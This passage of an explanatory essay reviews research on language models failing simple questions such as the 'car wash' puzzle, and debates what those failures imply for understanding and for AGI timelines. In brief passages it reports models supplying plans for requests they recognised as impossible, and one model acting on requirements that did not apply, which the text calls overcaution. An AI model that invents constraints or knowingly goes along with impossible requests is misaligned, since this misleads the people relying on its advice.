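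In the follow-up, Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so its perfect score with the template doesn't show how much the template helped. Jo did correct the first paper frankly, and now thinks InterviewMate's original "drive" probably had little to do with the template.

### Measuring the pull of distance

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how close models came to giving the other answer, which a count of right and wrong answers doesn't show. They tested seven models that they could run on their own computers. They added the word "Final:" after the question and read off the probabilities the model gave to "walk" and "drive", with no written reasoning first.

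They expressed the result in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive":

*s* = ln(*p*(walk) / *p*(drive))

If the two answers are equally likely, the ratio is 1 and *s* is 0. If "walk" has a probability of 90 percent and "drive" 10 percent, the ratio is 9 and *s* is about 2.2. Reversing the percentages gives −2.2. Each additional point of *s* multiplies the ratio by about 2.7, so differences remain visible even when a model is almost certain. For example, *s* rises from 4.6 to 9.2 when the probability of "walk" rises from 99 to 99.99 percent.

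With the car wash 100 meters away, six of the seven models favored walking in all six wordings that Li and colleagues tried. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 for Qwen3.5-27B, or odds of about nine to one for walking, to 13.8 for Qwen3-4B, or about a million to one. The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, averaged −2.4 and favored the right answer, driving, in every wording.

Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and asked the same question about a trip to get coffee. The answer should depend on the distance for coffee but be "drive" at every distance for the car wash, so a model that reasons perfectly would have a flat graph of car wash scores. No model's graph was flat, and the car wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee scores, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97.

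Mentioning a car wash did shift Qwen3-32B toward driving, but far too little to outweigh a short distance. At 10 meters, the model scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. It first favored driving at 5 kilometers for coffee and at 2 kilometers for the car wash.

A flat line is a rather strict standard. Someone who is almost sure that the car is at home should still become slightly more confident in "drive" as the distance grows, because driving is the better choice for a long trip on either reading. GPT-OSS-120B favored driving at 10 meters, and its scores still fell with distance. The damning result is that the other six models favored walking until the car wash was at least 200 meters away, and in most cases a kilometer or more.

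In another test, Li and colleagues replaced either the words about distance or the words about the goal and compared how much the score changed. An early version of the paper reported that distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. The revised version shows that this ratio depends heavily on the replacement words. It ranges from 0.5 to 38, and they now treat it only as a rough ranking. Distance still had more influence in 20 of the 21 comparisons.

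The models also got similar questions about a gas station and a tire shop wrong. The tire question is a poor test because it describes a flat tire and counts "drive" as correct, while the same paper elsewhere lists driving on a flat as an example of something a person can't do. These measurements are of a model's immediate answer, which may differ from the one it gives after writing out its reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B, which did best here, chose driving only once in ten runs of Wunderlich's test, which used a slightly different wording and distance.

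### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model could pass the car wash question by favoring the more laborious option whenever a question looks like a trick. To check for this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. One question in each pair has an unstated requirement, and changing a few words removes it in the other. In their earlier, looser set, for example, the second version has the user going to the car wash to buy a gift card, so walking is fine. They had 22 trained people check the 100 pairs and ran ten models on them in July 2026, seven times per question.

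Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time when the requirement applied and 82 percent of the time when it didn't. GPT-5.4 scored 92 and 69 percent. The people who checked the questions scored about 96 and 90 percent, but their ratings also decided which questions stayed in the set, which inflated their scores. The models sometimes miss a requirement, and they often act on one that doesn't apply.

In sixteen of the pairs, as in the car wash question, something had to be at the destination. These pairs were the hardest for eight of the ten models. When the requirement applied, GPT-5.4 answered correctly 47 percent of the time and Meta's Llama 4 Scout 28 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models said "drive" 46 percent of the time on average.

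Results on the pairs also suggest that instructions may not fix the problem. Li and colleagues tested three instructions on each of four models. One instruction was to list the conditions for reaching the goal before answering. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly made a model better at telling the two versions apart, by about four percentage points. On the earlier set of questions, listing conditions had raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score from 51 to 58 percent, but the whole gain came from questions without a hidden requirement. On questions with one, its score fell from 67 to 57 percent.

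This limits what Jo's experiments can show. Jo used only a question whose answer is "drive", so the template may have made Claude consider what the errand required, or it may have made Claude more likely to recommend driving in general. Asking about the gift card as well would have shown which.

### Salience bias

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, called the wider problem salience bias, a model's tendency to work on the prominent details of a question, especially numbers, while overlooking a condition that the task depends on. They tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that sound like ordinary planning problems but can't be carried out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. A model passed if it pointed out the impossibility and didn't supply a plan anyway.

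Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8 percent of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5 percent. Eight of the 12 models passed less than 30 percent of the time. On average, the models did worse when a request contained more irrelevant numbers, which fits Li and colleagues' results on distance.

These scores don't show how often the models make such mistakes in normal use, because Wu and colleagues kept the requests that a strong model got wrong and rewrote the ones it got right. Marcus and Davis had filtered their GPT-3 prompts in a similar way in 2020. The requests also differ from the car wash question, which has a good answer.

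Models often noticed the problem but made a plan anyway. Wu and colleagues report that the Chinese model GLM-5.1 complied 86 percent of the time after recognizing a trap, but this figure excludes the cases in which it recognized the trap and refused. Including them brings the rate closer to 60 percent.

They argue that the models have the necessary common sense but that the way the request is framed suppresses it. To test this, they took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked again, either pointing out the trap or asking directly about the fact involved. More than 90 percent of the new answers were correct. This is good evidence about those cases, but little evidence about the many requests where a model showed no sign of noticing the problem. Simple warnings in the prompt also raised scores considerably. But every request in the test was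 impossible, so a model could have scored higher by becoming suspicious of everything, and the test could not have detected this.

Across these experiments, a prominent number repeatedly leads models toward the wrong answer, though they can often state the overlooked fact when asked about it directly. Jo found large gains from better instructions, as did Wu and colleagues. But only Li and colleagues checked whether the instructions did harm where no hidden requirement existed, and their gains mostly disappeared.

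### Newer models

Jo tested only two versions of Claude Sonnet. Li and colleagues tested 17 models, with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the strongest. Wu and colleagues tested models as recent as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, but gave them impossible requests. None of them tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September.

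For models between these, Opper's site has mostly single answers. In Opper's *I need to wash my car*, Claude Fable 5 recommended driving and Grok 4.3 recommended walking. In *i want to wash my car*, where the models could read each other's answers, Grok 4.3 recommended driving. In a larger poll, *I want to wash my car*, 37 of 50 models recommended walking, but the poll included small models such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The pages are undated, and one answer per model is weak evidence, as Wunderlich's ten-run test showed.

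The question has also become too well known to be a reliable test, as the one about "strawberry" did. Fable 5's answer described it as "a fun little logic trap", and an answer in another of Opper's polls, titled *I want to wash my car*, cited the finding that 71.5 percent of people choose driving. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, told the company's magazine that the example no longer worked because models had learned it from Reddit, but the polls and the results on new tires suggest that it still worked on many models.

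### Two readings of the same screenshots

According to IBM's article, skeptics on social media felt that the answers proved them right about AI's limits. One wrote, "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test," referring to the proposal that a machine should count as intelligent if it can pass for a person in conversation. Proponents blamed whoever wrote the question, and one called it a "stupid and unclear example." Danilevsky was closer to the proponents. She doubted the point of tricking a model into a wrong answer and said, "You can make a person do that."

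Both sides could use the screenshots because they showed one answer each from four chatbots, with no repeated runs and no clearer version of the question for comparison. Later tests complicated both sides' arguments. Within days of the post, five models had answered correctly ten times out of ten, so the mistake wasn't one that every language model had to make. Sonnet 4.5 usually told people to walk even when the prompt said the car was in the driveway, so unclear wording wasn't the whole explanation. After the survey of 10,000 people, proponents could still point to the 28.5 percent who chose walking, and skeptics to the 46 models that did worse than the public.

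## Does failing a simple question show that a model does not understand?

Critics who share questions like the one about the car wash usually want to show more than that chatbots give bad advice. They think the errors reveal that language models don't understand what they write about. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who grasps a concept can apply it in easy cases.
2. Language models fail easy cases of concepts they seem to have mastered.
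3. So the models don't grasp those concepts, and their success on hard cases comes from something else.

The "something else" is usually resemblance to training text. In *GSM-Symbolic*, for example, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the argument depends heavily on the word "can". People often fail to do things they can do, so one wrong answer shows only that a model didn't apply a concept, not that it couldn't. Critics therefore need failures that recur when the question changes, and several groups have looked for them in controlled experiments.

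### Defining a rhyme scheme and using it

GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when it had to use the scheme, and then recognized that its words didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure a potemkin, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

They begin with the reason exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in fairly few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions *S* a keystone if it is a minimal set with this property:

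if *f* is a human interpretation and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. But if a language model can interpret a concept in ways no person does, it can answer every question in *S* correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere. Its score on an exam designed for people would then overstate its understanding.

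To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. When they had to use a concept they had defined correctly, they failed 40 percent of the time both at producing an example and at editing one. When asked a yes-or-no question about whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where guessing would score 1.

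Another test checked whether models' answers were consistent. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, and in a separate conversation the researchers asked it which one it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever did. But DeepSeek-R1 had failed about half the editing tasks, so a model can be consistent and still often be wrong.

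This is good evidence that models of that generation failed cases they should have found easy. It is weaker evidence that anyone who grasps a concept would pass, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people. They looked through the failures and judged that someone who understood the concept wouldn't fail in those ways. That judgment is convincing for GPT-4o's rhymes, but plenty of students can define a Shakespearean sonnet without being able to write fourteen lines of iambic pentameter. For the psychology questions, experts labeled Reddit posts for biases, and some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with those labels.

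Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They tried a stricter test, crediting a model with a concept only if it also classified several examples correctly. Models that passed were only modestly more reliable in their later answers.

### Changing the numbers in a school problem

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, had used a simpler method in 2024. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems, into templates, then filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each question. A model that had memorized the original answers could not pass these by recall. They also wrote versions with extra conditions and others with an irrelevant remark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models tested.

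| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The paper's best-known claim, that changing a question's numbers is enough to lower a model's score, is its weakest result. GPT-4o's score barely moved, and o1-mini's went up. The statistical test treated each score on the original questions as exact, but a model that gets 90 percent right on average will often score 87 or 93 on a particular hundred questions. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors objected to the test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues now concede in an appendix that the drop isn't statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

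For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the new versions. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, which contain somewhat larger numbers, nearly every model would show a drop.

Extra conditions hurt the small models badly, but they also make a problem harder for a child. They had no clear effect on o1-preview.

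The errors caused by irrelevant remarks are more troubling. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and a small Llama model subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another problem, o1-preview took 10 percent off a shopping bill because prices had been lower last year, although the question gave today's prices.

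One defense of the models is that people don't usually mention irrelevant facts, least of all in a math problem, so it's reasonable to look for a use for them. Some schoolchildren would probably subtract the kiwis too, though Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test any. But they did show some models eight solved problems whose solutions ignored a remark of this kind. That should have made the convention clear, yet it didn't help the two small models whose results they discuss.

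All these models are at least two years old, but the experiment's method is still useful because anyone can fill in the templates again with numbers no model has been trained on.

### Puzzles with hundreds of moves

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) made a larger argument in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

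Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models started to write less, although they had most of their token allowance left. Even when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size.

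In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, blamed the experiment. The clearest objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat for *k* people can take *N* pairs across only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. A boat for three can therefore take five pairs but not six, and the original experiment had counted models as failing on puzzles with six or more pairs.

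Lawsen was right about this, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those puzzles. But the models mostly failed even with three pairs. That version can be solved in 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made an illegal move after about four.

Lawsen also argued that a full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi wouldn't fit within the models' output limits. Some models had written that they would stop "to avoid making this too long". In response, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution would fit, and the collapse came with far fewer disks. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before a model could run out of space.

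Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen admits that the number of trials was small. A bigger problem is that the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have memorized the program. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model using tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a math exam. That comparison suits a test of integrating by hand better than a test of whether the student knows what an integral is.

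### Does a long puzzle count as an easy case?

Each move in the Tower of Hanoi is simple, but it is hard to make hundreds in a row without a mistake and without a physical puzzle to look at. If a solver gets each move right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will solve a five-disk puzzle (31 moves) 73 percent of the time and an eight-disk puzzle (255 moves) only 8 percent of the time. Accuracy can collapse as disks are added without any change in how well the solver understands the puzzle.

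*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Its version of the puzzle has ten disks with shuffled labels, so a memorized solution is useless, and the language model has to write out only the first part of the solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the required number of moves grew, but the decline followed the curve that the paper predicts from the accumulation of small errors.

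Shojaee and colleagues had tested one version of this idea by switching off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens. The model still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but a model can also slip without randomness.

But a constant rate of slips doesn't fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If it had got 99.8 percent of moves right, it would have solved five disks 94 percent of the time and should still have solved eight disks 60 percent of the time. Slips must therefore become more common as the puzzle grows, perhaps because there is more to keep track of. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which extends the approach to nine families of puzzles, similarly attributes the collapse to a limit on how long a model can keep track of the puzzle's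 state. *LEAD* (2026) describes an experiment that could separate the possible causes. The model receives the best strategy and must write down both its move and the resulting position, so a badly chosen move and a badly recorded position show up as different errors.

Newer models still have this limit. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models, Sol and Opus, on reasoning problems of adjustable depth. At a depth of 255, Sol answered one problem in 100 correctly and Opus answered none. Both models completed every answer, so output limits cannot explain the failures. When the models could write and run programs, they scored 88 percent, even with failed requests counted as wrong.

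These results are a good reason not to trust a model with a long calculation unless it can run code. They only weakly support the claim that models fail easy cases, since most people would also lose their place somewhere in 255 moves. The River Crossing failures support it better because the solution is short. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web. If so, the models depended heavily on familiar examples, as the critics say.

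### Knowing something and showing it

Linguists separate competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker says. A tired speaker who forgets the verb partway through a sentence still knows the grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argued that researchers should test both under similar constraints before concluding that one lacks an ability. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry", for instance, is a little like a person who has to spell a word they have only heard.

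The writer Gwern Branwen made a related point about GPT-3 in the same year. A good answer can show that a model has some piece of knowledge, but a bad answer can't show that the knowledge is missing, because a different prompt might bring it out. This warning was useful in 2020, when small changes of wording often turned a nonsensical answer into a sensible one, and it still holds for any single bad answer.

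As a general rule, though, it makes things too easy for the model's defenders, who can always say that the right prompt hasn't been found yet. The right prompt may also supply the missing knowledge itself, as Jo's follow-up question about the car wash nearly did. Good answers don't prove understanding either, since a model that says "drive" to everything will pass the car wash test.

A defender who blames performance should be able to name the obstacle and show that the ability appears once it is removed. Li and colleagues did something like this with their pairs of everyday questions. They added a clause stating the overlooked fact, such as that a couch is too heavy to carry, without giving the answer, and compared its effect with that of an equally long clause about the color of the couch's fabric. The useful clause raised Llama 4 Scout's score by 16 points more than the useless one, and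 GPT-OSS-120B's by 12 points more. So in some of the cases they got wrong, these models could use the fact once it was stated but had failed to bring it up themselves. This is still a serious fault for someone seeking advice, but it differs from not knowing that couches are heavy.

People also fail simple questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, even if they know that it was Noah. Nobody concludes that they don't understand who Moses was. The premise that anyone who grasps a concept can apply it in easy cases is true of people only if it allows for occasional slips like this one. Critics who allow for such slips in people can't refuse to do so for a model just because it is a model.

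### Mistakes that people don't make

The critics' best reply is that the kind of mistake matters more than the number. Someone who falls for the Moses question corrects the mistake and will probably catch the next trick question. GPT-4 worked out how many sisters Alice's brother has when Alice has one sister, but got it wrong when she has four, which hardly any person would do. Mancoridis and colleagues base their whole case on this difference. They argue that people's misunderstandings are few and orderly, while a model can have conflicting versions of the same concept.

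Part of the contrast with people comes from definitions. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" states that people "by construction" can't exhibit potemkins, so the framework assumes the contrast and the experiment doesn't measure it. The experiment did measure how often models contradict themselves, but the rate varied enormously between models, so self-contradiction can't be a necessary feature of the technology.

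More recent errors also look more orderly. On Li and colleagues' 100 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 erred only by acting on requirements that didn't apply, which looks more like overcaution than confusion. Going by each model's usual answers, the ten models together got only one pair exactly backwards, acting on the requirement only when it was absent. Li and colleagues also score how well answers follow the requirement, taking how often a model acts on it when it is present and subtracting how often it does so when it is absent. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88 and the human raters 0.87, while the other nine models scored lower, down to 0.41 for Llama 4 Scout.

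To the extent that the rejoinder is right, it also weakens the argument it is meant to defend. If models go wrong in ways that people don't, a good exam result is weaker evidence about a model than about a student, as Mancoridis and colleagues say. But a failure on an easy question is weaker evidence too. We expect someone who can't add small numbers to be hopeless at algebra because we know how abilities are correlated in people. If they are correlated differently in a model, its failure on a question about kiwis is weak evidence about its algebra. A critic who cites this difference to dismiss a model's successes should also account for it when interpreting the model's failures.

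Some critics think that no test of this sort could settle the matter. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, writes that a model that passes the bar exam behaves "as if" it knows the law, which is a weaker claim than saying it does know the law. He also finds it circular to judge a system by signs of intelligence that engineers designed it to produce. The objection has some force when a model consoles someone, since there is little to judge beyond the impression on the reader. It has less force for programming, where Salvaggio himself grants that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

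His view doesn't depend on the car wash or kiwi examples. If even a model that never made a mistake would only be acting as if it understood, then mistakes can illustrate his view but can't establish it. Arguing from errors makes sense for people who would change their minds if the errors stopped.

### One failure and many

A single wrong answer shows that a model can make that mistake with that wording and those settings. This refutes any claim that the model never makes it, and is a good reason to check the model's advice. It doesn't show how often the mistake happens or whether the model would repeat it if the question were rephrased.

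A failure is much stronger evidence that a model doesn't understand if it persists across new variants of the question. The variants have to be new enough that the model can't have memorized them, and some should have the opposite answer, so that a model can't pass by always answering the same way. The model should also get clear wording, room to reason and several tries at each variant. If it still fails, the simplest explanation is that it can't reliably apply the concept, even if it can recite facts about it. For most practical purposes, that is a failure to understand.

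Such a result still applies only to the models that failed. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, passed the car wash-type questions that GPT-5.4 often got wrong. The result also does not show that a model's success on hard problems comes from imitation. To test that, researchers would have to write new variants of the hard problems and see whether the model still solves them.

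## Do today's failures mean that AGI is far off?

Even if critics are right that language models lack something people have, AGI could still be close if developers can supply the missing part quickly. In 2023 most language models answered without working through a problem first, and within two years several companies had trained models to do so. Critics who conclude from today's failures that AGI is far off also have to show that what is missing will be hard to add. They usually argue that the method is at fault, so further work on the same kind of system won't help much.

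### Diminishing returns

In the keynote that R&D World reported, Marcus said people had been telling him for a quarter of a century that they would solve the problem next year "with a little bit more data". He has since gained an ally in Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" had argued that brute computing power always wins in the end, but he now praises Marcus for making the case against language models. Sutton's change of mind is striking, but it is an opinion rather than a measurement, and it doesn't mean he supports the alternatives Marcus prefers.

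The returns on scaling diminish in a fairly precise sense. As developers add computing power, the training penalty tends to fall along a curve of roughly this form:

*L* = *A* × *C*⁻ᵃ

*L* is the penalty, *C* is the computing power, and *A* and *a* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If *a* is 0.05, for instance, ten times the computing power cuts the penalty by about 11 percent. The next 11 percent cut requires another tenfold increase, so it takes ten times as much additional computing power as the last one.

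That is a steep requirement, but the curve doesn't show when useful abilities stop improving. A model that learns to get the last digit of a sum right has improved on very few tokens, so its average penalty hardly changes, but it can now do the sum. The curve also leaves out what a model gains later, when engineers train it on its own attempts. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Some of the field's leading figures still expect it to fall short. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the "age of scaling" lasted from 2020 to 2025 and was followed by an age of research.

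### Work that software can check

Critics have a stronger case when they say that progress has been uneven. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. Software can score a program by running its tests, or a math answer by comparing it with the right one, and it can do this millions of times. Nobody has an equally easy and reliable way to score a poem or a piece of career advice.

Brockman largely concedes this. In Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a 2026 interview, he said that developers had become very good at training models on tasks they could measure, but that poems were much harder to grade. His remedy is to have an AI system grade the work against written criteria. This may extend training to many more kinds of work, but the grader can share the faults of the model it grades and reward the same wrong answers, such as telling people to walk to the car wash.

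Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, explains the jaggedness of models in much the same way. In a 2026 talk that Dubach summarizes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said that models improve fastest in fields where software can check their answers. His example was a model that can restructure a 100,000-line program but still recommends walking to the car wash to get a car washed.

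Karpathy also thinks a model's strengths depend on what its developers chose to work on. According to jc-aiwiki's *Andrej Karpathy — From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, a set of unofficial notes on his talk, he said GPT-4 reportedly played chess better than its predecessor because OpenAI had added chess games to its training data. If so, the earlier model's bad chess didn't indicate a limit in the method. But the example also supports the critics, because a system isn't very general if its developers have to notice each weakness and collect data for it.

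### World models

LeCun thinks language models learn from the wrong material. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he called them "not a viable path" to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"*, 2026). He had explained why at a summit in India in February. He said that all the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the amount of visual data a child takes in over four years, and that no robot can yet do what a cat can do (Hindustan Times, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*).

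The comparison with a child is weaker than it sounds. Video is very repetitive, so a byte of it usually carries less information than a byte of text, and people who are blind from birth receive none of that visual data but are no less intelligent. The comparison with a cat is stronger, since robots are clumsy, but it counts only against definitions of AGI that include physical work, and Brockman's forecast does not include it.

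LeCun also says that an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions and that language models can't do this. That unqualified claim is hard to reconcile with models that repair software, because choosing a repair involves some prediction of what it will do. He acknowledged to Wired that language models are becoming "really good at generating code", as quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, but he doubts that the ability will carry over to the physical world, where events are noisy and hard to predict.

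LeCun's alternative is a world model built on a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns a scene into a compact summary. Another, the predictor, takes this summary and a proposed action and predicts the summary of the next scene. If *E* is the encoder, *P* the predictor, *x* the present scene, *a* the action and *y* the next scene, training reduces the distance between these two quantities:

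*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) and *E*(*y*)

The system predicts a summary of a scene rather than an image, so it can learn that a cup pushed off a table will end up on the floor without having to predict where every splinter lands. Engineers have to stop the encoder from giving every scene the same summary, because the predictions would then always be correct but contain no information about the scene. To plan, the system predicts the likely result of several actions and picks the action whose result is closest to its goal.

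Parts of this already work. Transformer describes a robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of the design, that moved particular objects on command even though it had never seen them before. So far, this kind of planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to develop the approach further, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026).

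The latest evidence from LeCun's side is a study that he and Randall Balestriero posted on October 29, 2026. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne...* (2026), they claim that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. If that holds up, it is a good reason to doubt that size matters most. But it would be little help in predicting when AGI will arrive until someone uses that better picture to build a system that does more of the work people do.

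Supporters of world models also point out how little experience people need to learn a skill. The Transformer article's writer qualified for a Florida driver's license after 50 supervised hours, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles and still make strange mistakes. The gap is real, but most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, and a system that needs far more experience than a person can still meet them wherever data is plentiful. Slow learning matters most for work that leaves few records or changes from week to week.

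LeCun's view of the timing is milder than his slogans. In June he told an audience in Paris that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way", Observer reports. In September he said that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge, but not within three years. That contradicts the boldest forecasts but is compatible with quite a few others. Transformer's article also accepts that language models might reach AGI before any alternative is ready.

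### Neurosymbolic systems

Marcus wants to join neural networks to the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. In a neurosymbolic system for moving blocks, a neural network might turn a camera image into statements such as "the small block is on the large block". A conventional planning program would then search for a series of legal moves that leads to the goal. The planner applies the rules exactly each time, so it still follows them after forty moves.

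In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a test of such a system by Timothy Duggan and three co-authors at Tufts University. They compared the hybrid with two vision-language-action models, which are related to language models and control robots, on a version of the Tower of Hanoi that uses blocks. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95 percent of the time and the better of the other two models 34 percent. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not seen before, it succeeded 78 percent of the time and the other two never succeeded. The hybrid also used close to a hundred times less energy.

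The Tower of Hanoi has exact rules, so it suits a planner about as well as any task could. Marcus acknowledges that the system is purpose-built and that the field still needs a general one that can work out for itself what each task requires. Until someone builds one, the experiment shows only that hybrids are better at some things language models do badly, not that they are closer to AGI.

Case and Danger went further in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* and left out neural networks altogether. Their program, AlexNot, solved 13.33 percent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. They then combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest and reached 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. The low cost is impressive,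 but they call the program a proof of concept and don't want the field to go back to symbolic methods alone.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. While playing unfamiliar games in a newer test, ARC-AGI-3, the model wrote itself compact symbolic notes on the state of each game and what the controls did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

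He may well have been right about what was missing. But if OpenAI supplied it within a few years, while building on its earlier models, then those models' failures were a poor guide to how long the fix would take. As Marcus complains, too little is known about how Astra works to tell how much of it is new. The boundary between language models and hybrid systems was already blurred before Astra, because a language model that can write and run its own programs is a loose hybrid. Critics who argue that AGI is far off because of how language models work have to explain why developers couldn't keep adding such parts to them.

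### Uneven but useful

Proponents of imminent AGI often begin with the failures that later models fixed. GPT-4 passed the questions about cookies and cranberry juice, and reasoning models learned to count the r's in "strawberry". This is a fair reply to anyone who said those particular errors would last, but a weaker one to Marcus, who complains that new errors keep appearing, as one did with "blueberry".

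Brockman says a system can have gaps and still count as AGI. The "70-80%" he gave Kantrowitz is his own sense of how close AGI is by his own definition, not a share of tasks or a test score. He admitted that deciding where to draw the line is currently more of a "vibe" than a science.

He also said that new models around December 2025 went from doing about 20 percent of a person's tasks to about 80 percent. He supported this with examples rather than measurements. One was a website he has long used as a test, which took about four hours and many prompts to get right for much of 2025. In December, a model built it from a single request.

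Even if the 80 percent figure is accurate, a model may not be able to do 80 percent of jobs. If a job has ten tasks and a model has an independent 80 percent chance of being able to do each one, it can do all ten only 11 percent of the time. A person still has to find the tasks the model can't do and do them. Such a model could still change an economy a great deal, and Brockman expects a massive shift even without further progress, but most people wouldn't call it AGI.

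### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known evidence that ability is rising quickly comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. The curve has roughly this form:

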